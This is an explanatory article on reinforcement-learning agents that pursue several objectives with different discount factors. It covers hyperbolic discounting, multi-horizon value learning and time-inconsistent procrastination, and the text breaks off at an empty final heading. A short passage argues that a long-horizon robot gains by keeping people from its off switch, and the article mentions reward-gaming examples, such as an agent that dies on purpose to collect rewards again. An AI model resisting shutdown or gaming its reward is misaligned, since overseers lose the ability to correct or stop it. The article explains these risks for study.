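# Agents with several objectives on different time horizons, and how they differ from single-reward optimisers

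## Background: reward, discounting and goals with different horizons

An agent with several objectives on different time horizons pursues more than one goal at once and looks further ahead for some goals than for others. For example, a student may want both a pleasant evening and to pass an exam in June, and a household robot may have owners who want clean floors today and a robot that still works in ten years. Reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn to act from numerical rewards, starts from a simpler agent with a single reward and one way of weighing delayed rewards, and the more complicated agent is easiest to understand by how it differs from this one.

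### The Markov decision process

The usual model of an agent that acts over time is the Markov decision process. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, illustrates it with an office robot that collects empty drink cans. At each step the robot is in one of two states, battery charged or battery low, and picks an action. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, if the battery is low, drive back to the charger. It then receives a reward, a single number, which is +1 for each can and −3 if the battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue the robot. The robot then moves to a new state, which depends partly on chance. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or the probability of each action, for every state, such as "search when charged, recharge when low".

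"Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. The chapter treats this as a requirement on the designer, who must include in the state everything about the past that affects the future. For example, if old batteries drain faster than new ones, the state must include the battery's age. A Markovian reward likewise depends only on the present state and action.

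The agent tries to maximise its expected return, which in the simplest case is the sum of all future rewards. If a robot collects cans forever, this sum is infinite whether it collects one can per step or two, so the sum cannot be used to rank the two policies. Discounting future rewards is the standard way to solve this problem.

### The discount factor and the horizon

The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The return becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now and r₁ is the reward one step later. If the rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, this sum is finite.

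A steady reward of 1 per step has a discounted return of 1/(1 − γ), and this number is used as the agent's horizon, a rough measure of how far ahead it looks. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) also interprets γ as the probability, at each step, that the agent survives to the next one. Under that interpretation, 1/(1 − γ) is the expected number of steps the agent gets.

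Rewards beyond the horizon still count. With γ = 0.9, the horizon is 10 steps, but about 35% of the total weight lies beyond the tenth step. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, defines the effective horizon more strictly, as the number of steps that hold all but a chosen small fraction of the weight. The last column below uses this definition with a fraction of 1%.

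| Discount factor γ | Horizon 1/(1 − γ) | Worth now of a reward of 1 due in 10 steps | Steps that hold 99% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 0.001 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.35 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.90 | 459 |

All of these figures are in steps, and a step can be any length of real time. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that acts once a second has a horizon of under two minutes, while one that acts once a day has a horizon of more than three months. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses "time horizon" differently, to mean the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled human would need.

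The discount factor alone can change what an agent does. Suppose the can-collecting robot collects an average of one can per step by searching and 0.2 by waiting (the numbers here are invented). A search on a charged battery leaves it charged nine times in ten, and a search on a low battery runs it flat one time in ten. The rewards for cans and the penalty for running flat stay the same while γ changes. With γ = 0.5, a robot with a low battery does best to keep searching, which has an expected return of 1.27, against 0.97 for recharging first. With γ = 0.9, it does best to recharge immediately, which has an expected return of 8.26, against 8.11 for searching once more before recharging.

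Engineers often treat the discount factor γ as a setting to tune so that an imperfect learner behaves well. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand count it among the design choices in setting up a learning problem, and their results support the idea that a shorter planning horizon can help, especially when the agent cannot see the whole state. But γ can also be part of the goal itself. Someone who gives the next century nearly full weight wants something different from someone who cares mainly about this week. This second reading makes objectives with different discount factors interesting, because making the factors equal would change the agent's goals.

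### One reward, one discount factor, one policy

An agent with a single Markovian reward and a single fixed discount factor always has an optimal policy that is stationary, meaning that it depends on the current state but not on the date or the history. For example, if recharging on a low battery is best today, it is best on every later day when the battery is low.

*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Silviu Pitis, 2019) gives a short proof that an agent can act optimally by following the same rule every day, provided it ranks tomorrow's options today just as it will rank them tomorrow. The proof starts with any optimal plan, even one whose rules change from day to day. Using the plan's first-day rule today and starting the whole plan tomorrow is also optimal, because the original plan is optimal from any state the agent might reach tomorrow. Repeating the delay forever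 leaves only the first-day rule, applied every day. An agent with one fixed discount factor meets the ranking condition, but agents that add up objectives with different discount factors may not.

Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) date the hypothesis to 2004. They explain that if intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, as the computer scientist John McCarthy defined it, the hypothesis implies that solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI. They add that any system that achieved everything we mean by goals may also have to maximise a reward, at least implicitly, whatever its design. The hypothesis is disputed, and Pitis (2019) points out that although fixed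 discounting works well for games and other well-defined tasks, nobody has established that it suits human preferences in general.

Arguments about AI safety also usually start from a single-reward agent, partly because of this apparent generality and partly because such an agent is easy to reason about from outside. Its reward, discount factor and environment together determine which policies are best for it. The textbook chapter already contains one of the standard warnings, that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces may find a way to take them even if doing so loses the game.

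The horizon also matters to these arguments. If somebody switches the robot off for good, it collects no more cans and loses all of its expected return. With the numbers above and a charged battery, that loss is about 1.9 at γ = 0.5 and about 9.2 at γ = 0.9. The longer its horizon, the more a robot of this kind gains by keeping people away from the switch, even though nobody put self-preservation into its reward.

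### Several objectives at once

The multi-objective version of the model replaces the single reward with a vector that has one entry for each objective. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) uses the same discount factor for every objective. *Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks* (Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues) gives a more general definition, in which each objective has its own discount factor. The value of a policy is then also a vector, whose entry for objective *i* is the expected sum of that objective's rewards, discounted by its own factor γᵢ.

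Suppose that the can robot has a second objective, its own upkeep. A step of searching earns the reward list (1, 0), for cans and upkeep, and a step spent servicing itself earns (0, 0.1). Cans have a discount factor of 0.9 and upkeep has one of 0.99. Four possible plans have these values:

| Plan | Cans (γ = 0.9) | Upkeep (γ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Search for ever | 10 | 0 |
| Service for ever | 0 | 10 |
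| Search for 10 steps, then service for ever | 6.5 | 9.0 |
| Service for 10 steps, then search for ever | 3.5 | 1.0 |

Searching first and servicing later does better on both objectives than the reverse order, so it Pareto dominates the reverse order. One plan Pareto dominates another when it is at least as good for every objective and better for at least one. A plan is Pareto optimal when no available plan dominates it. Even searching for ever is Pareto optimal, because every other plan collects fewer cans.

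Putting the cans first is better because the two objectives have different discount factors. A ten-step delay reduces the value of the cans by 65% but the value of the upkeep by only 10%, so the agent does better to pursue the more heavily discounted objective first. If both objectives had a discount factor of 0.9, the two orders would give (6.5, 0.35) and (3.5, 0.65), and neither would dominate the other.

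Many plans are usually Pareto optimal. To choose one, the agent needs to turn the list of values into a single number, which is called scalarisation. The most common method is a weighted sum, with positive weights that add up to 1. With equal weights, searching for 10 steps and then servicing scores highest of the four plans, at 7.8. With a weight of 0.8 on cans, that plan's score falls to 7.0 and searching for ever scores highest, at 8.0. The agent may also abandon its chosen plan later, a problem known as time inconsistency. When a robot with equal weights reaches the tenth step and consults the same table again, it will put off servicing for another ten steps.

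Weighted sums can fail to select a balanced policy even when all objectives share the same discount factor. Suppose that three policies are worth (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). Neither of the first two dominates the third, but no weighted sum will select it. If the weights sum to 1, the third policy always scores 4 and the better of the other two scores at least 5. A scalarisation that maximises the lower of the two values would choose the third policy. If the agent can toss a coin between the first two, however, it gets (5, 5) on average, which is better than (4, 4) on both objectives. Hayes and colleagues explain that the average is the right measure for someone who experiences the results of many runs, such as a commuter who makes the same journey every day. A patient who gets one course of treatment experiences only one outcome, and would probably object to a treatment chosen at random.

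They also give a practical argument for keeping the objectives separate. If an owner asks a single-reward robot why it knocked over a vase instead of swerving, the robot can report only that swerving had a value 3.451 lower. A robot with separate objectives could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the family dog by half a percentage point. The owner can then tell whether the robot misjudged the dog's position or gave too much weight to avoiding the dog.

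### Objectives and horizons are separate matters

It is easy to run together having several objectives and having several horizons, and an agent can have either without the other.

Most work on multi-objective reinforcement learning assumes that all the objectives share one horizon. One example from Hayes and colleagues is a wind turbine whose operator wants both high output and little wear on the parts. If both objectives have the same discount factor γ, maximising a weighted sum of their returns is equivalent to maximising the return of a single reward. If the rewards at step *t* are aₜ and bₜ, the weighted sum is w₁Σγᵗaₜ + w₂Σγᵗbₜ, which equals Σγᵗ(w₁aₜ + w₂bₜ), the ordinary discounted return of one combined reward. With two different discount factors, there is no common γᵗ to factor out, so this rearrangement doesn't work.

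An agent can also value one objective over several horizons. Fedus and colleagues built agents that receive a single stream of rewards, such as the score in a video game, and learn its value under many discount factors at once. The action with the highest estimated value can depend on the discount factor. When the can robot's battery is low, searching has the higher estimated value at γ = 0.5, but going to the charger has the higher value at γ = 0.9. The rewards for cans are the same in both cases, and only the discounting of later rewards differs.

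Agents with several objectives, each with its own horizon, combine the two complications. Their objectives differ both in what counts as good and in how quickly it loses value with delay. Fedus and colleagues mention two earlier designs of this type. In 2015, Edwards, Littman and Isbell proposed splitting a reward into components, each with its own discount factor. In 2018, Burda and colleagues presented a system for games that are hard to explore, which has one discount factor for the game's own rewards and another for rewards that the agent generates internally.

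An agent's objectives may be its own competing drives, or they may belong to different people whom it serves, possibly from different generations. Pitis (2023) applies the same mathematics to both cases in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*. His example of the second case is a household robot that works for Alice and her husband Bob, who need not be equally patient. When the objectives all belong to one person, the weights on them represent how much she cares about each, but in the robot's case they determine how much Alice's wishes count relative to Bob's.

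## Learning a separate value for each horizon

An agent whose objectives have different discount factors needs a separate value estimate for each objective. It can learn these estimates simultaneously from a single stream of experience. Most research on how to do this concerns agents that value only one reward over several horizons.

### One update per discount factor

Temporal-difference learning is the standard way to estimate values from experience. The agent stores a number Q(s, a), its estimate of the return from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step it compares this number with a slightly better informed one, the reward it has just received plus γ times its estimate for the next state and action. The gap between them is the temporal-difference error, and the agent closes a small part of it:

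Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here *r* is the reward, *s′* and *a′* are the next state and action, and α is the learning rate, a small number such as 0.1. The agent does not have to wait for all the later rewards, because it uses its estimate for the next state in their place.

The agent learns a value for each horizon by running one copy of this update for each discount factor. All copies use the same states and actions, but each uses its own reward if the objectives have different rewards. Suppose the can-collecting robot searches, finds a can, stays charged and is about to search again. Its estimates for searching in this state are 1.5 cans at γ = 0.5 and 8 cans at γ = 0.9. The errors are 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 − 1.5 = 0.25 and 1 + 0.9 × 8 − 8 = 0.2, so with α = 0.1 the estimates rise to 1.525 and 8.02. If the robot also has an upkeep estimate of 5 at γ = 0.99, the same step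 lowers it to 4.995, because searching earned no upkeep reward.

These estimates also depend on what the agent will do later. In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) average over the possible next actions, weighting each by the probability that the whole agent takes it, so all their estimates describe the same behaviour. Q-learning, a common alternative, uses the next action with the highest estimate. If it is applied separately for each discount factor, each estimate describes an agent that makes every later choice using that discount factor alone.

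One intermediate horizon cannot always replace several. In an example from Samiei and colleagues, the left branch of a fork gives an immediate reward of 10, while the right branch gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. With a discount factor of γ, the right branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. A very impatient agent and a very patient one would both go left, but an agent with a discount factor halfway between theirs would go right.

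### Why long horizons are harder to learn

Longer horizons make returns noisier. If the reward at each step varies independently and by the same amount, the variance of the discounted return is 1/(1 − γ²) times the variance of a single reward, which is 1.3 times at γ = 0.5 and 50 times at γ = 0.99. The difference between a good action and a bad one may be a single can in both cases, so at γ = 0.99 the agent needs about 38 times as many sampled returns to detect it equally reliably. Temporal-difference learning avoids some of this noise by using an estimate in place of the later rewards, but *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) notes that the variance of its updates also grows sharply as γ approaches 1, which makes training slow and unstable.

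Agents also learn slowly about distant rewards. Suppose an agent repeatedly walks down a corridor of 100 steps with a reward of 1 at the far end, and its value estimates all start at zero. The first walk changes only the estimate for the last step, the second also changes the estimate for the step before it, and the estimate at the entrance stays at zero until the hundredth walk. This delay hardly matters at γ = 0.5, because the reward is worth almost nothing from the entrance, but at γ = 0.99 the reward is worth about 0.37 there, and the agent's estimate is still zero after 99 walks.

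Engineers can speed this up by letting each error also correct the estimates for earlier steps, giving less credit to steps further back. In the agent of Samiei and colleagues, the credit for a horizon of about 500 steps falls to a tenth after ten steps, so the agent would still have to walk the corridor many times. In 2019, Romoff and colleagues proposed speeding up learning by splitting a long-horizon value into several components with shorter horizons.

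These difficulties may explain why the longest horizon is often not the best setting, even when the task weights all rewards equally. Samiei and colleagues had agents collect 40 items scattered in two clusters on a grid, and tried discount factors with horizons of 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 steps, as well as no discounting. The best horizon was 16 steps when the clusters were tight and 32 when they were spread out. In a second task, with one distant goal and patches of lava to avoid, horizons from 32 to 512 steps did well.

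### Two reward streams in random network distillation

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes an early system that made separate value estimates for two kinds of reward, the game score and a bonus for seeing new things. The bonus helps in games like Atari's *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards can lie hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player, and an agent that learns only from the score may never find the first one. To calculate the bonus, the system passes the game screen through a neural network with fixed random weights and trains a second network to predict the first one's output from the same screen. The second network's error is small on familiar screens and large on unfamiliar ones, so it can be used as the bonus.

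The agent treats this bonus differently from the score when a game ends. If a "game over" ends the stream of future bonuses, a curious agent becomes too cautious to try a difficult jump towards a secret room. If the score stream continues past a "game over", however, the agent can grab an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this forever. The agent's network therefore has two outputs, or value heads, one for the score and one for the bonus. Each head can have its own discount factor, and the agent can add the two values together because a return is a sum of rewards.

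When Burda and colleagues trained agents on the bonus alone, the agents found more rooms with a discount factor of 0.999 than with 0.99, and one run found 21. With the score added back, a higher discount factor for the score improved performance, but a higher one for the bonus hurt exploration. Having two heads was no advantage in itself, since a single head did slightly better when both streams stopped at "game over" and had a discount factor of 0.99. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level, a record in 2018 for a system without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state.

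Later work did not always use separate discount factors. The agent in *When should agents explore?* (2021) has a separate head for the same kind of bonus but uses a discount factor of 0.997 for both streams. The bonus is also a doubtful example of a second goal, because its designers added it to help the agent find points and judged the agent by its score.

### From many exponential values to one hyperbolic value

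In 2019, Fedus and colleagues asked how an agent could learn with hyperbolic discounting, which experiments suggest people, monkeys, rats and pigeons use. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward after a delay of *t* is worth 1/(1 + kt) of its immediate value, for some positive number *k*. Temporal-difference learning relies on a discount factor γ that is the same at every step, but the hyperbolic factor changes with the delay. Fedus and colleagues solved this by building the hyperbola out of exponential curves.

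With k = 1, the derivation takes one line:

∫₀¹ γᵗ dγ = [γᵗ⁺¹/(t + 1)]₀¹ = 1/(1 + t)

The average of γᵗ over all discount factors between 0 and 1 is therefore exactly the hyperbolic discount. At a delay of 1 the average is 1/2, at a delay of 2 it is 1/3, and at a delay of 9 it is 1/10. Multiplying both sides by the reward at each delay and adding up over all delays gives the hyperbolic value of a policy on the right and the average of its exponential values on the left. An agent that has learned the exponential values can thus average them to get the hyperbolic value. For other values of *k*, it uses γᵏ in place of γ. The calculation requires the sums to be finite, so Fedus and colleagues restrict it to tasks that end. A reward of 1 per step forever would have a hyperbolic value of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite.

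*Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) had already shown that a collection of exponentially discounting "micro-agents" behaves like one hyperbolic discounter. Fedus and colleagues implemented the idea in a deep neural network. All horizons share most of the network, and each discount factor adds only a small final layer, so extra horizons add little computation.

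A network can use only a limited number of discount factors, so their spacing affects accuracy. Ten evenly spaced factors from 0.05 to 0.95 give an average discount of 0.087 at a delay of 10, close to the correct 0.091. At a delay of 100, however, they give 0.0006 instead of 0.0099, because even 0.95^100 is only about 0.006. Fedus and colleagues therefore place more of their factors near 1.

They compared their agent with Rainbow, a strong Atari system of the time, and it did better on 14 of 19 games. They then trained a version that learned all the horizons but acted on a single exponential value, and found no significant difference between the two versions. The improvement therefore seems to have come not from hyperbolic choice but from learning many horizons at once, which gave the shared part of the network more to learn from.

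### Preference reversal

Hyperbolic discounting can reverse a person's preference between two rewards when both are delayed by the same amount. Fedus and colleagues give the example of a stranger who offers $1 million today or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the $1 million today. If the choice were between $1 million in 365 days and $1.1 million in 366, many would wait the extra day.

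With k = 1 per day, a million today is worth 1 and 1.1 million tomorrow is worth 1.1/2 = 0.55. If both payments are pushed back a year, they are worth 1/366 = 0.00273 and 1.1/367 = 0.00300, so the larger sum is worth more. The two are equal when the first payment is nine days away. An agent that recalculates these values each morning, measuring delay from that day, will plan to wait for the larger sum but switch to the smaller one when the first payment is less than nine days away. An exponential discounter never switches, because it compares 1 with 1.1γ at every distance.

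Hyperbolic discounting can also be interpreted as sensible. If γ is the probability of surviving each step and the agent considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, its chance of surviving *t* steps is 1/(1 + t). Fedus and colleagues take this argument from a 1998 paper by Sozou. But an agent that has survived for a year has good evidence that its surroundings are fairly safe, so it should no longer treat every γ as equally likely. If it updates this way, it has no reason to change its mind about the money.

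### The objection to fixed weights

Moghimi and colleagues object that Fedus and colleagues' 2019 agent does not account for the passage of time. The agent combines its exponential values with the same weights at every step, so its policy is stationary. But the best way to carry out a plan made under hyperbolic discounting generally depends on how much time has passed since the plan was made. The agent in effect restarts its hyperbolic discounting at each step, and its behaviour is not guaranteed to be optimal by any single fixed standard. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl had made the same criticism in 2022.

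Their correction keeps the separate exponential values and changes the weights over time. If the discount factor γᵢ starts with weight wᵢ, its weight at step *t* is wᵢγᵢᵗ divided by the sum of these terms over all the factors. Smaller factors therefore lose weight faster. Bayes' rule gives the same formula when each factor is treated as a possible survival rate, since an agent that keeps surviving has more reason to doubt the low rates.

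The can robot with a low battery shows the effect. Suppose that it gives equal weight to γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and compares two plans:

| Plan | Value at γ = 0.5 | Value at γ = 0.9 | Average | With the weights for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge now and whenever the battery is low | 0.95 | 8.26 | 4.60 | 5.65 |
| Search once more, then recharge whenever it is low | 1.12 | 8.11 | 4.62 | 5.62 |

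The second plan scores slightly higher, so the robot searches. If the battery is still low at the next step, a robot with fixed weights compares the same averages and searches again, and it may keep searching until the battery runs out. With the correction, the weights at the next step are 0.36 and 0.64, so recharging scores higher and the robot recharges as planned.

The objection assumes that the ranking at the start is the one that counts. Moghimi and colleagues say that their solution assumes pre-commitment: they are designing an agent that makes a plan at the start and carries it out. The fixed-weight agent may be a better model of a person who changes their mind as the payday approaches.

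One test of the correction used a simulated put option, which pays the amount by which a share price is below 100. The price fluctuates around 100, and at each step the agent either cashes in or waits for a lower price. The corrected agent earned higher returns than the fixed-weight agent. It also did better at landing a simulated spacecraft in wind.

The larger test covered 50 Atari games, with three training runs per game for each agent. The corrected agent and the multi-horizon agents it was compared with each learned values for ten discount factors.

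| Comparison | Games in which the first agent did better | Median improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected weights against fixed weights | 39 of 50 | 18.1% |
| Corrected weights against fixed weights with a clock | 33 of 50 | 8.0% |
| Corrected weights against acting on the longest horizon only | 36 of 50 | 17.0% |
| Corrected weights against a single horizon (γ = 0.99) | 40 of 50 | 51.3% |
| Acting on the longest of ten horizons against a single horizon | 30 of 50 | 9.6% |

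The second row is the fairest test of the correction. The corrected agent receives the current time step as an input, and giving the fixed-weight agent this clock removes more than half of its median disadvantage. In the last two comparisons, the agents that act on one exponential value have no clock, so the 51.3% overstates what the discounting itself achieved. Moghimi and colleagues also left out several of the hardest exploration games, including *Montezuma's Revenge*. The last row is further evidence that learning extra horizons helps even an agent that acts on only one of them.

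Another experiment modelled an investor with two financial goals, one available halfway through and a later one worth twice as much. Over 30 periods, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 achieved the early goal in 27.5% of simulations and the late one in 69.8%. A hyperbolic agent achieved the early goal in 43.8% and the late one in 58.7%. Its average total undiscounted utility was slightly lower, at 1,612 against 1,670. Whether this makes it a worse agent depends on whether the investor is that impatient.

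### Several horizons in the brain

Dopamine neurons are the main biological candidate for implementing temporal-difference learning because their activity resembles the temporal-difference error. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* reports that a circuit between dopamine neurons and the nucleus accumbens computes something close to γ times the present value minus the previous value. The shape of the circuit's response determines γ, so a circuit with a differently shaped response could have a different horizon.

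There is evidence that time horizons differ within one brain. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* compares dopamine signals in three parts of the rat striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens. The signals were slowest in the ventral part, faster in the dorsomedial part and fastest in the dorsolateral part. The same gradient appeared in how far back past rewards affected the signals and in how steeply the signals discounted future rewards. Samiei and colleagues, who include Paul Masset, also cite two 2025 papers, one by Masset and colleagues and one by Sousa and colleagues, as evidence that distinct dopamine neurons encode value over different timescales.

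An animal, like an artificial agent, can have several horizons and only one goal. A reward of 1 after one step and a reward of 2 after two steps are both worth 0.5 at γ = 0.5, so an animal with only this horizon could not tell them apart. At γ = 0.9 they are worth 0.9 and 1.62. A second horizon therefore adds information about the timing and size of a reward, which is useful even to an animal whose only goal is food.

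Samiei and colleagues built an artificial agent of this kind that learns a value for each horizon and state-dependent weights for mixing them. The agent adjusts the weights to predict total undiscounted reward, so all of its horizons serve one goal. Over a sequence of three tasks it earned between 36 and 40 points per episode, about as much as an agent using the best single discount factor for each task. The weights were less reliable, and on the third task five runs favoured discount factors that do poorly on their own, although every run still collected the largest reward.

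Evidence of several goals would have to show that different signals track different rewards. For example, researchers could let a hungry and thirsty rat drink its fill, then check whether some dopamine signals stop responding to water while others still respond to food.

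## Adding up objectives with different discount rates

An agent that maximises a weighted sum of objectives with different discount factors may keep abandoning its plans, as the can robot did with its servicing, even if it has learned nothing new and still has the same objectives. This can happen even though Pitis derives the weighted sum from mild assumptions about rational preference.

### The Procrastinator's Peril

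In an example Pitis calls the Procrastinator's Peril, an agent must either play or work each day. Play earns 0.5 a day and has a discount factor of 0.5, because the agent cares much more about playing today than about playing later. Work earns 0.3 a day and has a discount factor of 0.9. Its benefits come late in any case, so working tomorrow is nearly as good as working today. Today's choice doesn't affect what the agent can do or earn tomorrow, and both objectives have a weight of 1.

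| Plan | Play (γ = 0.5) | Work (γ = 0.9) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work every day | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work every day | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best of these plans is to play today and work from tomorrow on. A day-by-day comparison shows that no other plan beats it either. The next table shows how much a day of play or a day of work adds to the total, as measured on day 0.

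| Day | Play | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.270 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.243 |
| 3 | 0.063 | 0.219 |

The days do not affect one another, so the best plan takes the larger number in each row. Play has the larger number only on day 0, and after that it falls behind by a larger proportion each day.

A committed agent makes its plan on day 0 and carries it out. It plays once, works on every later day and gets 3.20. A replanning agent makes a new plan each day, wrongly expecting to keep to it. On day 0 it also plays and intends to start work on day 1. But on day 1 it measures delay from day 1, so it again compares 0.5 with 0.3 and plays. This happens every day, so the agent gets 1.00, the lowest total of the four plans.

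Every morning, putting off work for one more day appears to raise the total from 3.00 to 3.20. The agent would get this gain only if it started work the next day, which it never does.

Pitis calls this behaviour "plainly irrational". The replanning agent does badly by its later rankings as well as by the day 0 ranking, so the criticism does not depend on giving day 0 authority over what the agent wants later. On day 5 it faces an endless run of play worth 1.00 by that day's ranking, when an endless run of work would be worth 3.00. Every day's ranking places constant work above constant play, and the rankings differ only in which day should be the single day of play.

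Changing the weights can stop the procrastination. If the weight on work doubles, a day of work adds 0.6 today, and both agents work from the start. But this changes what the agent wants, and by the original weights, an agent that never plays gives up 0.20 for nothing. A smaller change that leaves play ahead on day 0 does not help, because work eventually overtakes play at any weights, so the replanning agent still puts off work for ever.

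An agent with a single fixed discount factor is both time-invariant and time-consistent, but each of the two agents here has only one of these properties. The replanning agent is time-invariant, meaning that it ranks futures by the same rule every day, with delays counted from that day. The committed agent is time-consistent, meaning that the plan it judged best at the start is still the one it judges best later. To stay consistent, it has to change the relative weights of its objectives as time passes, as the corrected agent of Moghimi and colleagues does. By day 5, the weight of play relative to work has fallen to about 5% of its value on day 0.

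### The best plan depends on the date

With one fixed discount factor and a Markovian reward, some stationary policy is always optimal, but none is in the Procrastinator's Peril. The problem has only one state, so a stationary policy must play with the same probability *p* every day and otherwise work. Its expected value is 3 − 2*p*, which is at most 3.00, so every stationary policy falls at least 0.20 short of the best plan.

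In *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* (1994), Eugene Feinberg and Adam Shwartz showed that when an agent adds up rewards with different discount factors, there may be no stationary policy that comes close to the best possible value, even if the policy may randomise and the numbers of states and actions are finite. But in finite problems there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the state and the date, and that becomes stationary after some step. In the Peril, for example, the agent can play on day 0 and work every day after that.

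*Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions* (Carmon, 2007), a student report that Shwartz supervised, shows most clearly why the state and the date are enough to choose the best action. It makes the date part of the state, uses the largest discount factor for everything and moves the remaining difference into the rewards. In the Peril, the common factor is 0.9. Work still gives a reward of 0.3 a day, but play gives 0.5 × (0.5/0.9)ᵗ on day *t*, which is 0.50 on day 0, then 0.28, 0.15 and 0.09. This is now an ordinary problem with one reward and one discount factor, so the best action depends only on the state, which includes the date.

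The committed agent always counts days from day 0, while the replanning agent in effect restarts the count each morning, which restores the reward for play to 0.50.

Different discount factors do not always tempt an agent to reset the date to the start when it replans. In *Mixed Criteria*, a survey of the field, Feinberg and Shwartz mention costs that fall at different rates, such as the price of computing hardware. Suppose that a firm discounts money by a factor of 0.9 a year and that the parts it needs get 30% cheaper each year. Its revenue then has a discount factor of 0.9, while the cost of parts has one of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. If the firm reconsiders its plan after three years, it uses the new, lower prices and reaches the same plan. Replanning undoes the original plan when the discount factors describe preferences that the agent measures from the present day, but not when they describe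 changes in the world.

An owner who dislikes weights could instead set a minimum for one objective and maximise the other. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards*, by Feinberg and Shwartz, treats this case. If any policy meets the minimum requirements, there is an optimal policy that becomes stationary after some step. Before that step it may have to randomise, but this adds at most as many extra actions as there are requirements. For example, suppose the agent in the Peril must maximise the value of work while keeping the value of play at 0.6 or more. Playing on day 0 provides 0.5. To provide the other 0.1 while losing the least value from work, the agent plays on day 1 with a probability of 0.4, and from day 2 it always works. A minimum does not prevent procrastination, though, because an agent that applied the same minimum afresh each morning would play every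 day.

### The most patient objective wins in the end

In the long run, the committed agent acts as if its most patient objective were its only one. At every step, a less patient objective's weight relative to a more patient one shrinks by the same factor, the ratio of their discount factors, so any initial advantage it has, however large, eventually disappears.

The can-collecting robot, with its discount factors of 0.9 for cans and 0.99 for upkeep, shows how little the weights matter to this. The earlier comparison of four plans included a switch from searching to servicing only at the tenth step. If the robot can switch at any step, these are the best plans for different weights:

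| Weight on cans | Weight on upkeep | Steps of searching before the robot services itself for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 25 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 39 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 73 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 97 |

Raising the ratio of the weights from 1 to 999 postpones the switch by only 72 steps. A committed robot would spend almost all of its existence on upkeep even if upkeep had a weight of 0.001, which a designer might consider minor.

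A replanning robot with any of these weights would never service itself, because at each step searching now is worth more than servicing now. The same weighted sum of objectives can therefore lead to opposite long-run behaviour, depending on whether the agent keeps to its first plan.

These examples are easy because today's action does not affect tomorrow's options. *Eventually-stationary policies for Markov decision models with non-constant discounting* (Carmon and Shwartz, 2008) sets out the general argument, adapting the work of Feinberg and Shwartz. The argument compares a loss with a gain, both measured from the step at which the agent acts. The loss is the least that the most patient objective can lose from a single action that is not optimal for it. The gain is the most that all the other objectives together could get in return. When both are discounted back to the start, the loss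 shrinks more slowly than the gain, so after some step no gain can make up for the loss. From then on, every action of an optimal policy must also be optimal for the most patient objective alone.

In the Peril, a day of play reduces the work objective by 0.3, and the play objective can never gain more than 1.00, the difference between always playing and never playing. Discounted to day 0, the loss on day 2 is 0.243 and the largest possible gain is 0.250, so the argument does not yet rule out play. On day 3 the figures are 0.219 and 0.125, so the agent must work. The best plan starts work earlier, on day 1, because one day of play cannot produce gains as large as the calculation allows for.

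The less patient objectives still break ties after this date. If several actions are equally good for the most patient objective, the agent chooses between them using the next most patient objective, once enough time has passed for that objective to outweigh the remaining ones. For example, if the robot had two equally good ways to service itself and could pick up a can during one of them, it would pick up the can every time.

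Near-ties, however, can delay the changeover. Suppose that a day of play in the Peril also did 0.299 worth of work, perhaps because the game was educational. Playing would then reduce the work objective by only 0.001 a day, and the best plan would be to play for 11 days before starting work. Carmon points out that as the difference between two actions gets smaller, the guaranteed date of the changeover moves later without limit. The date is always finite, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it soon.

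The agent may also do permanent damage before the changeover. Suppose a single day of play lost the agent its job for good, and play had a weight of 4. Playing for ever would be worth 4.00 and working for ever 3.00, so even the committed agent would play on day 0. The work objective would then get nothing, even though it is the more patient one. After the changeover, the agent does the best it can for the work objective, but it may have few options left.

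### Limits of the rule

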